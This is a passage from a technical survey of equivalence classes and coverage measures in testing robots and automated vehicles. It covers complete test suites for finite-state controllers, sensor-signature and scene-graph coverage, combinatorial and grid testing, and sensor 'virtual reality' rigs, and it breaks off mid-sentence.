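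In the small worlds, the ring controller passes in A4 and fails in B3, although two worlds in the class of rings should give the same result. If the software is wrong, engineers can correct it so that both tests agree. If it is working as intended, the class was too broad, and the tester can divide the rings by the spacing of their doors. Cheng and Yan give the example of a detector that misses a white trailer truck in heavy snow. Experts might respond by adding a category for snow and separating white vehicles from the rest.

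Splitting a class doesn't fix the detector, which still fails to detect the truck, and the new class contains a failure that the engineers have chosen to accept. The split can also lower coverage, because separating clear from snowy weather divides both the daytime and night-time classes, and some of the resulting classes may have no test yet.

If the inputs are numbers, a computer can choose where to split. Each category then divides one input into intervals, and a split is a cut at some value. An optimiser looks for the cut with the largest safety margin ε, under three conditions:

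1. After the cut, all tests in the same class have the same result.
2. Every test in the divided interval is at least ε away from the cut.
3. Every input within ε of the new test, whether or not anyone has tried it, has the same result as the new test.

The third condition keeps the optimiser from creating a class around a single point. The problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program if the evaluation function is linear and the neural network is made of *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Standard solvers can handle such programs, but they become too slow for large networks. Cheng and Yan use a faster method, moving in small steps from the new test towards each of its nearest neighbours until the result changes. The shortest of these distances determines the cut.

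They tried the shortcut on two small driving networks. The first keeps a car in its lane using six inputs, such as the car's sideways velocity and its distance from the lane's centre. They divided the network's steering output into five ranges, from strong left to strong right, and counted two sets of input values as equivalent if their outputs fell in the same range. Each of the six inputs began as a single interval.

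| Tests | Intervals for the six inputs | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 |

Cheng and Yan observe that new cuts became rare after about 40,000 tests, because most new tests agreed with the old ones. But the number of classes is the product of the six interval counts, and it grew faster than the number of tests. Even if every test had landed in a different class, 1,000 tests would have reached 2% of the classes and 80,000 would have reached 0.7%. Agreement is also easy when classes are this small, because a class with only one test can't contain a contradiction.

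The second network, an adaptive cruise control, had three varying inputs. After 10,000 tests, the car's own speed had 307 intervals, the distance to the car in front had 70, and the relative speed had 5, which makes 107,450 possible classes.

The cuts also depend on the order in which the program considers the inputs. When Cheng and Yan reversed the order for the lane-keeping network, the first 1,000 tests produced 15,552 possible classes instead of 50,960. The classes describe the network's behaviour, but other classes would also fit the tests. They also do not show whether the behaviour is right, because the evaluation function compared steering ranges and not verdicts. A network that steered strongly left throughout a class would satisfy the function even if the road went right.

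### Complete test suites

A finite set of tests can prove that a controller is correct if it has few internal states. The tester finds out which controller it is by feeding it readings and observing the commands it returns, just as a robot finds out which world it is in by sending commands and observing the readings.

As an example, take a controller for the ring robot that starts out clockwise and turns round at every door. It has two states, one for each direction. After a reading of N it takes a step in its current direction, and after D it reverses and then takes a step. Suppose the tester knows that the controller on the bench has at most two states and can reset it before each test. Three tests are then enough:

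| Readings | Correct commands |
|---|---|
| N, N | clockwise, clockwise |
| D, N, N | counterclockwise, counterclockwise, counterclockwise |
| D, D, N | counterclockwise, clockwise, clockwise |

The controller's first command after N is clockwise if N comes at the start and counterclockwise if N follows a D. The controller must therefore have two different states, and a single N reveals which one it is in. Each test makes one transition, then uses a final N to check where it led. Together with the first D, the tests cover both readings from both states, so no part of the controller's behavior is left unchecked.

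This is the *W-method*, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently. If the specification has n states and the controller has at most m, the test suite is

P · Σ^(≤m−n) · Σ^(≤1) · W

Each test begins with a sequence from P, which reaches one of the specified states. It continues with up to m − n arbitrary readings, which lead to any extra states the controller might have. One more reading triggers the transition being tested, and a sequence from W identifies the resulting state. Here P consists of the empty sequence and D, and W contains only N.

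The tests needed depend on m. Suppose the controller has a third, hidden state, which it enters at the second door and in which it fails to turn at the next one. This controller passes all three tests, but the sequence D, D, D exposes the fault. The suite for m = 3 has six tests, one of which begins with that sequence. In this example, k extra states require 3 × 2ᵏ tests, so ten extra states require 3,072 and twenty require more than three million. The number grows faster when there are more possible readings. For the robot vacuum cleaner with 24 combinations of readings, each extra state can multiply the number of tests by 24.

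No finite test suite works without some such assumption, just as no finite run can show that two worlds of unlimited size are equivalent. But Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, consider a small limit on extra states unrealistic, because one more yes-or-no variable in the software can double the number of states.

Vaandrager and Melse limit how deeply the extra states are hidden instead of how many there are. They assume that each state of the controller can be reached by some sequence in P followed by at most k readings. For the turning controller and k = 1, this allows up to five states, and the same six tests are complete for all controllers that meet the assumption. Vaandrager and Melse prove that suites from the W-method and several related methods have this stronger property, although those methods were designed only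 for a limited number of states. The smaller suites from the H-method do not always have it. Under either limit, the tests can still miss a fault that appears only after one long and exact sequence of readings.

If testers can read the source code, they can check the number of states directly. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, do this for a supervisor that watches over a person and a robot sharing a welding cell. It monitors three hazards, such as a person standing near the active welder, each of which can be inactive, active or under control. That gives at most 27 states. Their method has five steps:

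1. Combine the conditions in the specification, each either true or false, and keep the combinations that some input satisfies. These are the input classes.
2. Treat each class as a single symbol, which turns the specification into an ordinary finite-state machine.
3. Generate a complete suite for this machine with the H-method.
4. Replace each symbol with an actual input from its class.
5. Run the tests on the supervisor's code.

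Gleirscher and Peleska analyse the code to confirm that it has the right number of states and the right conditions. Passing the test suite then proves that the code behaves like the specification. Showing that the specification keeps people safe requires a separate model of the people, the robot and the equipment.

### Representative inputs for symbolic machines

The W-method needs a finite list of inputs, but a distance or a speed can take infinitely many values. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) describes complete testing with large data types as a research challenge and input classes as a possible solution. Peleska and Huang have since developed versions of this idea, including the theory behind the five steps above. In their latest work, *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (September 2026), Huang and Peleska show that testers sometimes need fewer inputs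 than there are classes.

A *symbolic* finite-state machine has conditions and formulas on its transitions instead of single inputs and outputs. In Huang and Peleska's example, the input x is a whole number, and the machine can check whether it is positive, whether it is even and whether it lies strictly between −10 and 10. These three conditions divide the inputs into eight classes. The output is one of five formulas: 0, x, x², 2x or x + 1.

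Four inputs are enough to represent the eight classes: −11, −2, 7 and 14. At each step, the specification applies one condition and the controller under test applies one, which may be the wrong one. The inputs therefore need to include an example of every pair of conditions, such as "positive and even", but not of all three together. They must also separate any two formulas that differ where the conditions overlap. These four inputs do so because the five formulas give five different values for each input.

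Suppose that after a first positive input the controller should check whether the next input is even, but instead checks whether it is positive. The inputs 7 and then 14 expose the fault. The specification and the faulty controller both output 14 for the first input. For the second input, x = 14, the specification outputs x, or 14, and the faulty controller outputs x + 1, or 15. A second input of 7 would not have exposed the fault, because both would have output 8.

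The general proof takes any sequence of inputs and replaces each input, one at a time, with a representative that meets the same two conditions and gives different results under the two formulas in use if they differ there. Each machine still follows the same transitions as before. If the machines agree on all sequences of representatives, the formulas must agree at every step, so the machines also agree on the original sequence. A test suite that is complete for the four inputs is therefore complete for all whole numbers.

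The result requires a known limit on the number of states and finite lists of the conditions and formulas that the controller might use. Engineers can sometimes extract the conditions from existing software. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) derives input classes from undocumented, compiled vehicle programs. In one example, a function returns the position of the first 1 in a binary number, or a special value if there is none. The method finds two classes, numbers with a 1 and numbers without. A single test of the first class could miss a fault that affects only the seventh position. Classes taken from code also can't reveal a condition that the programmer forgot, so testers need classes from the specification as well.

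### Controllers that tests cannot tell apart

A tester with a finite set of test worlds can't tell some controllers apart, just as a robot can't tell some worlds apart with its sensors. For example, the ring controller that turns at doors and one that also turns after reading N twice in a row send the same commands forever in the A worlds, where doors and blank walls alternate and the robot never reads N twice in a row. Adding A8, A10 and any number of larger rings of the same kind would not separate the two controllers, but a single run in B3 separates them on the third move.

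The number of such controllers is enormous. If runs last ten moves, a deterministic controller is in effect a table of 2,046 entries, with one command for every sequence of one to ten readings. With two commands to choose from, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible tables. Each run checks ten entries. Running the robot in all seven small worlds checks at most 26, because worlds in the same class give identical runs and the first two readings are D and N in every world. Testers need a reason to believe that the remaining entries, at least 2,020 of them, are right too. A limit on the controller's number of states is one such reason. Such a limit is plausible for a supervisor with 27 states, but not for a neural network that carries thousands of numbers from one step to the next.

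Some differences between controllers don't matter for the test. In an example from *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021), a machine with three states passes a suite of four tests, which proves that it meets one requirement. A fifth test shows that the machine still differs from the reference model, because its last output is 1 instead of 0. Testers who care only about the requirement can leave out the fifth test.

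Other differences don't show up in any ordinary building. The bench test D, D, N is one of the three that prove the turning controller correct, but no ring with fixed doors can produce it. The robot would read D on its starting cell, step counterclockwise, read D again, turn round and step back onto the starting cell, where it would now have to read N. Testers can run this test only by feeding the readings straight into the controller or by removing the door while the robot is next to it.

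## Classes used in testing robots and vehicles

Testers of cars and mobile robots usually start by sorting worlds according to the data a vehicle's sensors recorded, or a description a person wrote, such as "pedestrian crosses from the right". These classes are simpler than indistinguishability classes.

Either kind of grouping can be coarser or finer than the robot's own classes. It is *coarser* if worlds the robot cannot tell apart always fall in the same group, and *finer* if every group lies inside a single indistinguishability class. Many groupings are neither. A program that uses only the robot's readings cannot separate two indistinguishable worlds, because a deterministic robot has the same history in both. The program's groups are therefore coarser than the robot's classes or equal to them. Groups based on a floor plan or a simulator's settings can separate such worlds.

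There is less research on coverage than on simulation. Chur and colleagues count 43 papers about testing robots in simulation, and report that people in the field consider robot testing fragmented and often ad hoc. For self-driving cars, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found 26 publications on coverage. Eight measured coverage of predefined scenarios, and six measured coverage of the situations a vehicle can face. The most common measure was the share of requirements tested, which doesn't sort environments into classes.

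### Signatures from sensor data

Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023), in *PhysCov*, computed classes from a vehicle's sensor data and its own motion. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the vehicle's current state and dynamics to work out which area it can physically reach.
2. Discard the sensor data from outside that area.
3. Approximate what remains by a simple geometric shape and write the shape as a short list of numbers, the *signature*.
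4. Count the distinct signatures in all the tests.

The second step is based on the idea that things the vehicle cannot reach matter less to its behaviour. The third step deliberately discards detail, though the user can choose a more precise shape that takes more computation. Hildebrandt and colleagues expect environments with different signatures to produce different behaviour. They treat tests with equal signatures as likely to produce the same behaviour, which is a uniformity hypothesis in Bougé's terms.

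PhysCov was tried on two vehicles in two simulators. The simulators were HighwayEnv and BeamNG, according to the accompanying code in Hildebrandt's *PhysCov* repository, which also includes a study of real drives from Waymo's open dataset. Coverage had a "high-positive correlation" with the number of crashes the tests found. Adding tests tends to raise both numbers, so the correlation is most informative among test sets of the same size.

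To see what such signatures merge, suppose we keep only five beams of a car's lidar, one straight ahead and two on each side at 30 and 60 degrees. The car drives at 10 metres per second and we look two seconds ahead, so it can reach about 20 metres. We divide this distance into four bins of five metres, numbered from the nearest, and put a beam in bin 4 if it hits nothing within reach. Five beams with four bins each give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible signatures.

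| Surroundings | Signature, left to right |
|---|---|
| Empty square | 4 4 4 4 4 |
| Wall across the road, 25 metres ahead | 4 4 4 4 4 |
| Child 10 metres away, 15 degrees to the right | 4 4 4 4 4 |
| Pedestrian 6 metres straight ahead | 4 4 2 4 4 |
| Lamp post 9 metres straight ahead | 4 4 2 4 4 |
| Pedestrian 4 metres straight ahead | 4 4 1 4 4 |

The complete lidar scan would differ in all six cases. The signature puts the child and the empty square in the same class because neighbouring beams are about five metres apart at that distance, and the child stands between two of them. It puts the pedestrian and the lamp post in the same class because it records neither shape nor exact distance. The signature's classes are much coarser than the car's own.

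Each signature describes a single moment, while an indistinguishability class concerns whole runs. For example, if the car drives about five metres forward, one of its side beams hits the child and the signature becomes 4 4 4 2 4, whereas in the empty square it stays at 4 4 4 4 4. The signature also depends on speed. At 20 metres per second the car can reach 40 metres, and with four bins of ten metres the signature for the wall is 4 3 3 3 4.

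Suppose the tests recorded 256 moments, each with a different signature. With four bins, coverage is 256/1,024, or 25%. Splitting one bin in two raises the number of possible signatures to 5⁵ = 3,125. The same recordings still give 256 different signatures, so coverage falls to 8% even though the car and the tests are the same.

Using more bins can lose some of the old distinctions. For example, bins of five metres separate obstacles at 4.5 and 5.5 metres, but five bins of four metres each put both obstacles in the second bin.

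Many signatures may also be impossible where the car drives. On a straight road between walls eight metres apart, a car in the middle always has its outermost beams in bin 1. The next two beams can each be in bin 1 or 2, depending on obstacles, and only the centre beam can take all four values. That leaves 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 signatures, so even a complete set of tests on this road would cover only 1.6% of the 1,024.

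### Grouping scenes by their contents

Distance bins contain little information about what an object is. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) therefore grouped camera images by their *scene graphs*. Each graph has a node for each object and links for the spatial relations between objects. For example, it might record that the test vehicle has a car ahead of it in the same lane and a cyclist to its right. Images with equal graphs belong to the same class, even if the car's colour or the weather differs.

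In a simulation study of camera-based vehicles, S3C separated the classes of inputs that cause failures better than existing techniques. Its classes are also easier to discuss than a list of distances, because an engineer can see from a graph which situation is missing. Woodlief and colleagues also applied S3C to open datasets and found both potential and shortcomings.

*Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* describes a tool that generates scene graphs in the driving simulator CARLA. Users can adjust how detailed the graphs are. Adding a relation, such as "near" or "far", splits classes as adding a distance bin does.

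Scene graphs are coarser than the car's classes if a program builds them from the camera image, but not necessarily if it builds them from the simulator's list of objects. That list may include a cyclist who is completely hidden behind a van. The graph then separates the scene with the cyclist from the same scene without one, though the two look identical to the camera. But it merges scenes that differ only in whether a car is red or blue, so its classes are neither finer nor coarser than the car's. The hidden cyclist can still change the test's verdict.

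Several newer methods build on descriptions of whole scenes. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, combine the road map with relations such as leading, following and driving in the opposite direction. They object that existing approaches usually check factors one at a time or in limited combinations. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) breaks scenes into smaller parts and compares how often each occurs in driving data from Boston and Singapore. Singapore had higher coverage for many parts, while Boston had more examples of a vehicle driving ahead. Coverage fell as a parameter, n, increased. To keep the cities comparable, the study fixed n at the mean number of times the combinations of parts occurred.

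Other researchers train a model to assign the classes. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of traffic conflicts from SHRP2, a large study of human drivers. The conflicts include running off the road, nearly hitting the car in front and turning across another vehicle's path. The researchers took 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from a fleet of autonomous vehicles and checked which of 68 conflict types each scene contained.

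Experts designed a mostly automatic labelling program that answered these questions for 10,000 scenes. Yildiz and colleagues used 8,000 of these scenes to train a model that processes images and text, and this model labelled the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to reproduce the first model's labels. SCOUT uses the numbers that the vehicle's perception software has already computed from its sensors, instead of camera images.

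On the 2,000 remaining scenes, the large model had an average F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT had 0.80. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model reports, and 1 is a perfect score. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, the large model took 69.4 seconds, and a person took 10 to 15 minutes. Because the reference labels were mostly automatic, the scores measure agreement with the labelling program more than with human judgement.

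The perception software discards some detail, so SCOUT's classes are coarser than the vehicle's and may change when the software is updated. Labelling errors matter most for rare conflicts. Suppose one type of conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but a labelling model wrongly reports it in one scene per thousand. Testers would find 90 recorded examples and count the class as covered, although the vehicles had never faced such a conflict.

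### Scenario categories and parameter ranges

In automated driving, people often define the classes before anyone collects data. *ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) uses three common levels of scenario. An *abstract* scenario names the elements and their relations, for example a truck that blocks the road ahead of a car. A *logical* scenario adds ranges of values, such as a car speed of 30 to 72 kilometres per hour. A *concrete* scenario gives each parameter a single value, so a simulator can run it. The logical scenario is then a tester's class, and each concrete scenario within its ranges is a possible representative.

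Pasch and colleagues define coverage as the number of concrete scenarios tested divided by the number of valid ones. A scenario is invalid if, for instance, an obstacle makes the robot's goal unreachable. A continuous parameter such as speed has infinitely many values, so testers have to divide its range into steps or draw a finite sample before the formula gives a number above zero. The percentage depends on those steps, as it did with the lidar bins.

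Categories of this kind usually ignore the vehicle's sensors. Ponn, Müller and Diermeyer (2020) showed in *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* that this can lead testers to the wrong scenarios. They modelled cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors, including how the surroundings and the type of object affect them. Different combinations of sensors gave significantly different results in simulation, which supports choosing scenarios separately for each vehicle. A manufacturer's list of scenarios for a car with radar may leave out those that matter most for a car without it.

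### Combinations of factors

As the number of factors in a scenario grows, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *Combinatorial testing* requires only that, for any t factors, every combination of their levels occurs in at least one test. This is called *t-wise* coverage, or *pairwise* coverage when t is 2.

Take three factors: day or night, dry or wet, and a clear or blocked lane. They have eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

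- day, dry, clear
- day, wet, blocked
- night, dry, blocked
- night, wet, clear

If the car fails whenever the lane is blocked at night, the third test exposes the fault. If it fails only when the lane is blocked on a wet night, it passes all four tests.

The savings grow with the number of factors. For five factors, the smallest possible test sets are:

| Tests contain every combination of | Four levels per factor | Five levels per factor |
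|---|---|---|
| any one factor | 4 | 5 |
| any two factors | 16 | 25 |
| any three factors | 64 | 125 |
| any four factors | 256 | 625 |
| all five factors | 1,024 | 3,125 |

A tester could therefore report full coverage after four tests or after 1,024, depending on t. The choice of t depends on how many factors the tester believes must coincide to cause a failure. If that belief is wrong, the pairwise classes are too broad, because each contains worlds with different verdicts.

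Researchers can sometimes run the whole grid to check a method that uses fewer tests. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) selects its tests adaptively, and one of its coverage measures counts which levels of each factor have occurred. The study also ran all 1,152 combinations in simulation as a ground truth for evaluating the method. None of these trials included obstacles or other vehicles, so the grid covers how a manoeuvre is carried out but not the decision to start one.

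Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several coverage rules. They divide each factor into levels and treat every combination of levels, or *cell*, as an equivalence class. Their *minimum scenario set* is the smallest set of tests that meets four conditions:

- Every cell on a chosen list has at least a set number of tests.
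- Some tests lie on the boundaries between levels.
- The tests contain every possible combination of levels of any two, or any three, influential factors.
- Every known malfunction, such as starting the manoeuvre too late, has its own tests.

They also calculate how many tests a cell needs. To estimate its success rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

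independent tests. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, that makes 185. Arab and colleagues state that this number guarantees the accuracy of every cell with the same overall probability, which is a mistake. The formula holds for one cell at a time, and with many cells the chances of an error add up. Dividing δ by the number of cells corrects this. For 1,165 cells, the number rises to 538 tests per cell, or about 627,000 in total.

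Arab and colleagues tested a regular grid of scenarios rather than a minimum set. In each scenario, a truck blocks a T-junction, and a planning program searches for a way to stop or steer around it. The main grid combined 43 speeds with 46 values of the time left before a collision. They ran one simulation in each of its 1,165 feasible cells, and further grids brought the total to 1,880 simulations. Steering manoeuvres avoided a collision in 81% of the cells on the main grid, compared with 45% for emergency braking alone. Only 22 cells had an unavoidable collision that a manoeuvre could make less severe. When a coarse grid of 25 simulations was used to locate the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions, the result was off by up to half a second.

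Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of the parameter space, meaning the 1,165 cells, all of which have a dry road and a truck moving at 10 kilometres per hour. Their full list of values for speed, time, friction and gap width gives 43 × 46 × 10 × 2 = 39,560 combinations, some of which are infeasible.

The simulations assume that the car's perception locates everything correctly, so the cells do not account for its sensors. In the simulations, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can stop on a dry road if it has at least 0.7 seconds before the collision, but it needs 2.4 seconds if friction is 0.3. A camera may show little difference between wet and icy asphalt. The cells therefore separate road conditions that the car can tell apart by braking, but perhaps not soon enough to try another manoeuvre.

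### Boundaries from failure probabilities

A grid needs many tests, and its rectangular cells fit poorly where the line between success and failure is curved, as it was at the T-junction.

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) presents GUARD, a method that estimates the probability that a vehicle meets its safety requirements at every point of the parameter space, instead of dividing the space into cells. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from nearby results and gives the uncertainty of the prediction. A probability threshold then divides the space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, and a search algorithm chooses the next tests.

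For example, testers might call a point safe if the model gives it at least a 95% probability of success. A point between two successful tests would probably count as safe, while one far from any test would remain unknown. Tu and colleagues found that GUARD significantly outperformed existing methods on a varied set of scenarios with many parameters.

GUARD's classes have no fixed relation to what the vehicle can sense. The safe region may contain both sunny motorways and dark alleys, which the vehicle can easily tell apart. Two settings that differ only in an object the sensors miss may lie in different regions if the vehicle hits that object in only one of them. Like Cheng and Yan's believed equivalence, GUARD's classes describe the results of one version of the software, but their boundaries can have any shape.

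The method also assumes that nearby settings have similar results, which is not always true of software. If a vehicle fails only at speeds between 41.2 and 41.3 kilometres per hour, successful tests at 41 and 42 could lead the model to classify every speed in between as safe.

### Repeated runs of the same configuration

RoboVAST, a framework by Pasch and colleagues, tests how much results vary within a class. They used it on a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with a standard navigation program and five indoor maps. One map was of a real university building of 7,000 square metres. They varied the robot's route, the noise in its laser readings, the share of readings that went missing, and the number and position of obstacles. They also varied one setting of the navigation program, the robot's assumed radius. This setting is part of the controller, so changing it doesn't create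 a new environment.

The campaign had 5,480 configurations with 20 runs each. It took about seven hours on a computing cluster and simulated 1,873 kilometres of driving.

| Quality tested | Configurations | Successful runs | Share of failed runs from configurations that always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,816 | 98.1% | 35.1% |
| Robustness | 1,792 | 82.8% | 32.8% |
| Safety | 1,872 | 61.2% | 94.0% |

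The performance tests compared the robot's path with an ideal one. The robustness tests checked whether the robot's estimate of its own position stayed accurate when its sensors were degraded. In the safety tests, a run failed if the robot came too close to an obstacle, even without touching it.

In the safety tests, most failures came from configurations that failed every time, such as those with many obstacles or a moving obstacle, so a single run would have exposed them. In the robustness tests, about two-thirds of the failed runs came from configurations that also had successful runs. A single run is much less informative for these configurations. One that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding in all of 20 runs.

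These success rates exclude runs in which the robot failed at startup. They cover 89,739 runs, compared with the 109,600 needed for 20 runs of every configuration. In the safety tests the shortfall is 31%, so a configuration may count as covered with far fewer than 20 results.

A configuration is coarser than the robot's classes in one respect, because random noise gives the robot different readings on each run. Pasch and colleagues also found that failures clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight hallways. Testers could therefore define classes by the features along a route, which may predict the verdict better than the choice of map. Pasch and colleagues plan to add all-pairs testing because they have too many factors to test every combination.

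### Different failures in one cell

A class can also contain several kinds of failure. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed opening. Two angles and the insertion depth determine where the needle starts. The paper divides the feasible starting positions into 5,075 cells, each about 0.8 degrees wide in both angles.

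The failures fell into seven patterns, defined by the path the needle took before its first safety violation. In the most common pattern, the needle went straight from the inside of the eye into forbidden tissue. In others, it entered the opening or left the eye before the violation.

| Method | Tests | Cells covered | Failures | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test in every cell | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
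| Random | 4 × 4,603 | 52% per run on average | 624 | 6 |
| Genetic search | 4 × 4,603 | 12% per run on average | 16,477 | 7 |

The genetic search started from areas that had looked risky in earlier trials and used each failure to choose further tests. It covered the fewest cells and found the most patterns. Part of its advantage over the complete grid comes from running 3.6 times as many tests. But random testing had the same budget and found one pattern fewer. Both methods found failures in cells where the single grid test had shown success or a different failure.

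The robot can make finer distinctions than the cells do, because different starting positions in one cell require different motor commands. Smaller cells would separate more of these positions but would require more tests. The seventh pattern, in which the needle starts in the opening and then enters forbidden tissue, occurred only once in the genetic search's 18,412 tests.

Classes can still help when testers suspect a particular fault. Jiang and colleagues compared a repaired controller with an older version that had a defect near the limits of its motors. In random tests, the overall failure rates were almost equal, at 3.4% for the repaired version and 3.3% for the defective one. When two motors were near their limits, the repaired version failed 4.3% of tests and the defective one 6.1%, but each version had fewer than 800 such tests, so the difference could be due to chance. The genetic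 search produced more than 10,000 such tests of each version, and the defective controller again failed more often, at 95.5% compared with 93.7%.

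## Building a test world that the robot takes for another

Nobody can build the endless corridor A∞, but a tester can put the ring robot in A2, where it gets the same readings and any deterministic controller therefore gives the same commands. To learn what a controller would do in an expensive or dangerous place, testers can likewise build a cheaper world from the same class. They still have to work out what the commands would have done in the original, because the same commands can have different outcomes in the two worlds.

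The substitute can be a device instead of a place. The ring robot could rest on a bench with its wheels in the air and a flap in front of its door sensor. If a motor switches the flap between "door" and "no door" each time the wheels turn one step, the sensor gives the same readings as in the corridor.

### A display for every sensor

Suomalainen and colleagues call this *virtual reality for robots*. They have in mind machines such as food delivery robots, which may lose their GPS signal, get stuck or get kicked. Some of these situations are hard to simulate, and others, such as crowds, are tedious or expensive to stage.

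Their equipment keeps a *virtual state*, s, which describes the world that the tester wants to imitate. The *virtual world generator*, which can be a program or a person, updates s as the robot moves. A rendering mapping r then gives an output d = r(s) for each *display*, meaning any device that stimulates a sensor. The *spoof mapping* σ gives the reading that this output causes, so the robot receives

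y = σ(r(s))

On the bench, the virtual state s is "door" or "no door", and the flap is the display. The virtual states, their updates and the resulting readings form a world. The test is faithful if the robot cannot distinguish this world from the one the tester wants to imitate.

A display for a bump sensor only has to push the bumper. For wheel sensors, the display can be a treadmill. For sonar, it can be a sound-absorbing surface with a microphone and a loudspeaker. A camera needs a screen, a lens that lets it focus on the screen at such a short distance, and a cover that keeps out other light. The screen needs a much finer resolution than the camera because nobody can align the two perfectly. The right picture depends on where the camera points, so the equipment has to track the robot.

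In *full* virtual reality, displays control every sensor. *Partial* virtual reality leaves some sensors exposed to the real surroundings, so testers can use a real slippery floor instead of a doubtful simulation of one. The real and artificial readings then have to agree. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a receiver that estimates its distance from radio towers by the strength of their signals. The signal from one tower places the receiver somewhere on a circle around it. With two towers, a tester can change one signal within certain limits and the circles will still cross, but at a false position. With three, a small change to one signal leaves no point where all the circles meet, which the receiver's software could treat as a sign of interference. To create a believable false position nearby,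 the tester has to adjust several signals together.

### How detailed the virtual world must be

The virtual world needs to reproduce only the differences that the robot's sensors can detect. Suomalainen and colleagues propose using each set in the common refinement of the sensors' partitions as one virtual state. For the vacuum cleaner described earlier, the displays then need to produce only 24 combinations of readings, whatever the room looks like.

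These sets determine the current reading but not always the next one. If the cleaner is far from a wall and moves forward, it may still be far away or may now be near. The generator therefore has to use the full physical state to calculate when the robot passes from one set to another. Suomalainen and colleagues list this as an extra computational burden.

A virtual world that works without this calculation needs one state for each group that partition refinement produces, which means three states for B3 and two for A6.

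With a camera, the number of sets becomes unmanageable. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256 to the power of 921,600 possible pictures, a figure with more than two million digits. Suomalainen and colleagues give the total as 640 × 480 × 256 × 3, or about 236 million, but that adds the possible values of each number instead of multiplying them. Testers can't list the sets, so they have to generate each picture from a detailed model of the scene.

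Knowing the robot's software can save much of this work. A sensor that the program ignores needs no display. If the program checks only whether an obstacle is closer than some threshold, the range finder's display needs just two outputs. But such equipment can become inadequate if a software update starts using the ignored data.

### A wall made of cardboard

Suomalainen and colleagues tried partial virtual reality on a Neato Botvac D5, a commercial robot vacuum cleaner with a bump sensor and a range finder. They treated its software as unknown and tested whether obstacles that affect only the bump sensor could confine the robot. The robot drove on a real floor with carpets and thresholds. One researcher served as both generator and display, holding cardboard against the bumper to keep the robot within a chosen area.

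The robot's map showed a smaller room than the map it made when it could go everywhere. The range finder still detected some of the room beyond the cardboard, but the robot treated those parts as impassable.

The test world was more like a room with a barrier that the range finder misses, such as a glass door. It was not equivalent to a smaller room with solid walls, because a solid wall would have blocked the range finder. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of how the robot behaves at glass doors than at brick walls.

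### Driving a controller into a chosen state

Displays can also produce series of readings that would never occur in an ordinary building. Testers can use these readings to put a controller into a particular internal state, such as the one in which a vacuum cleaner looks for its charger, and then see what it does. If they know all the controller's states and which one it starts in, they can find a suitable series of readings with an ordinary search.

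If they don't know the starting state, they need a single series that leads to the target from every possible start. Computer scientists call a series that brings all the states together a *synchronizing word*. To find one, a program picks two of the possible states and looks for a series that takes both to the same state. It applies this series to all the possible states, which leaves at least one fewer, and repeats until only one remains. If some pair can't be brought together, there is no synchronizing word. Once only one state remains, the program searches for a series that leads from it to the target.

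Suomalainen and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds a synchronizing word in time proportional to n³ + kn², where n is the number of states and k is the number of possible readings. The word's length is at most proportional to n³. With 100 states and 24 readings, n³ + kn² is 1.24 million, which is easy for a computer. But ten more yes-or-no variables in the software can multiply the number of states by 1,024, and n³ by about a billion. Suomalainen and colleagues think that trying to test every internal state of a complex robot may be "a somewhat hopeless endeavour".

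Some very simple controllers have no synchronizing word either. If two copies of the ring controller that turns round at every door start in opposite directions, they will never head the same way, because both reverse at the same readings. If the robot also had a bump sensor and always set off clockwise after a bump, one bump would synchronize the two copies.

### Robots that play the scenery

Shell and O'Kane, in *Reality as a simulation of reality*, use real robots as the display. Suppose a tester wants to know how a robot would behave in some world but has only a laboratory and several other robots. The laboratory provides an *illusion* of that world if, whatever the robot under test would do there, the other robots can arrange themselves so that

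h(x(k)) = ĥ(x̂(z(k))) for every step k

The left-hand side is the reading the robot would get in the imitated world at step k. The right-hand side is its reading in the laboratory at time z(k), when the scene for that step is ready. The full definition also allows several robots under test, and different laboratory robots may stand in for them at different steps.

If a driverless car in the middle of a line of cars senses only the distances to the car in front and the car behind, three cars are enough to imitate a line of any length. The car under test drives at the middle of its speed range, and the other two move to the required distances before it takes its next reading.

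This can take time, which Shell and O'Kane measure by the *slowdown*, an upper limit on the number of laboratory steps between one scene and the next. For the line of cars it is

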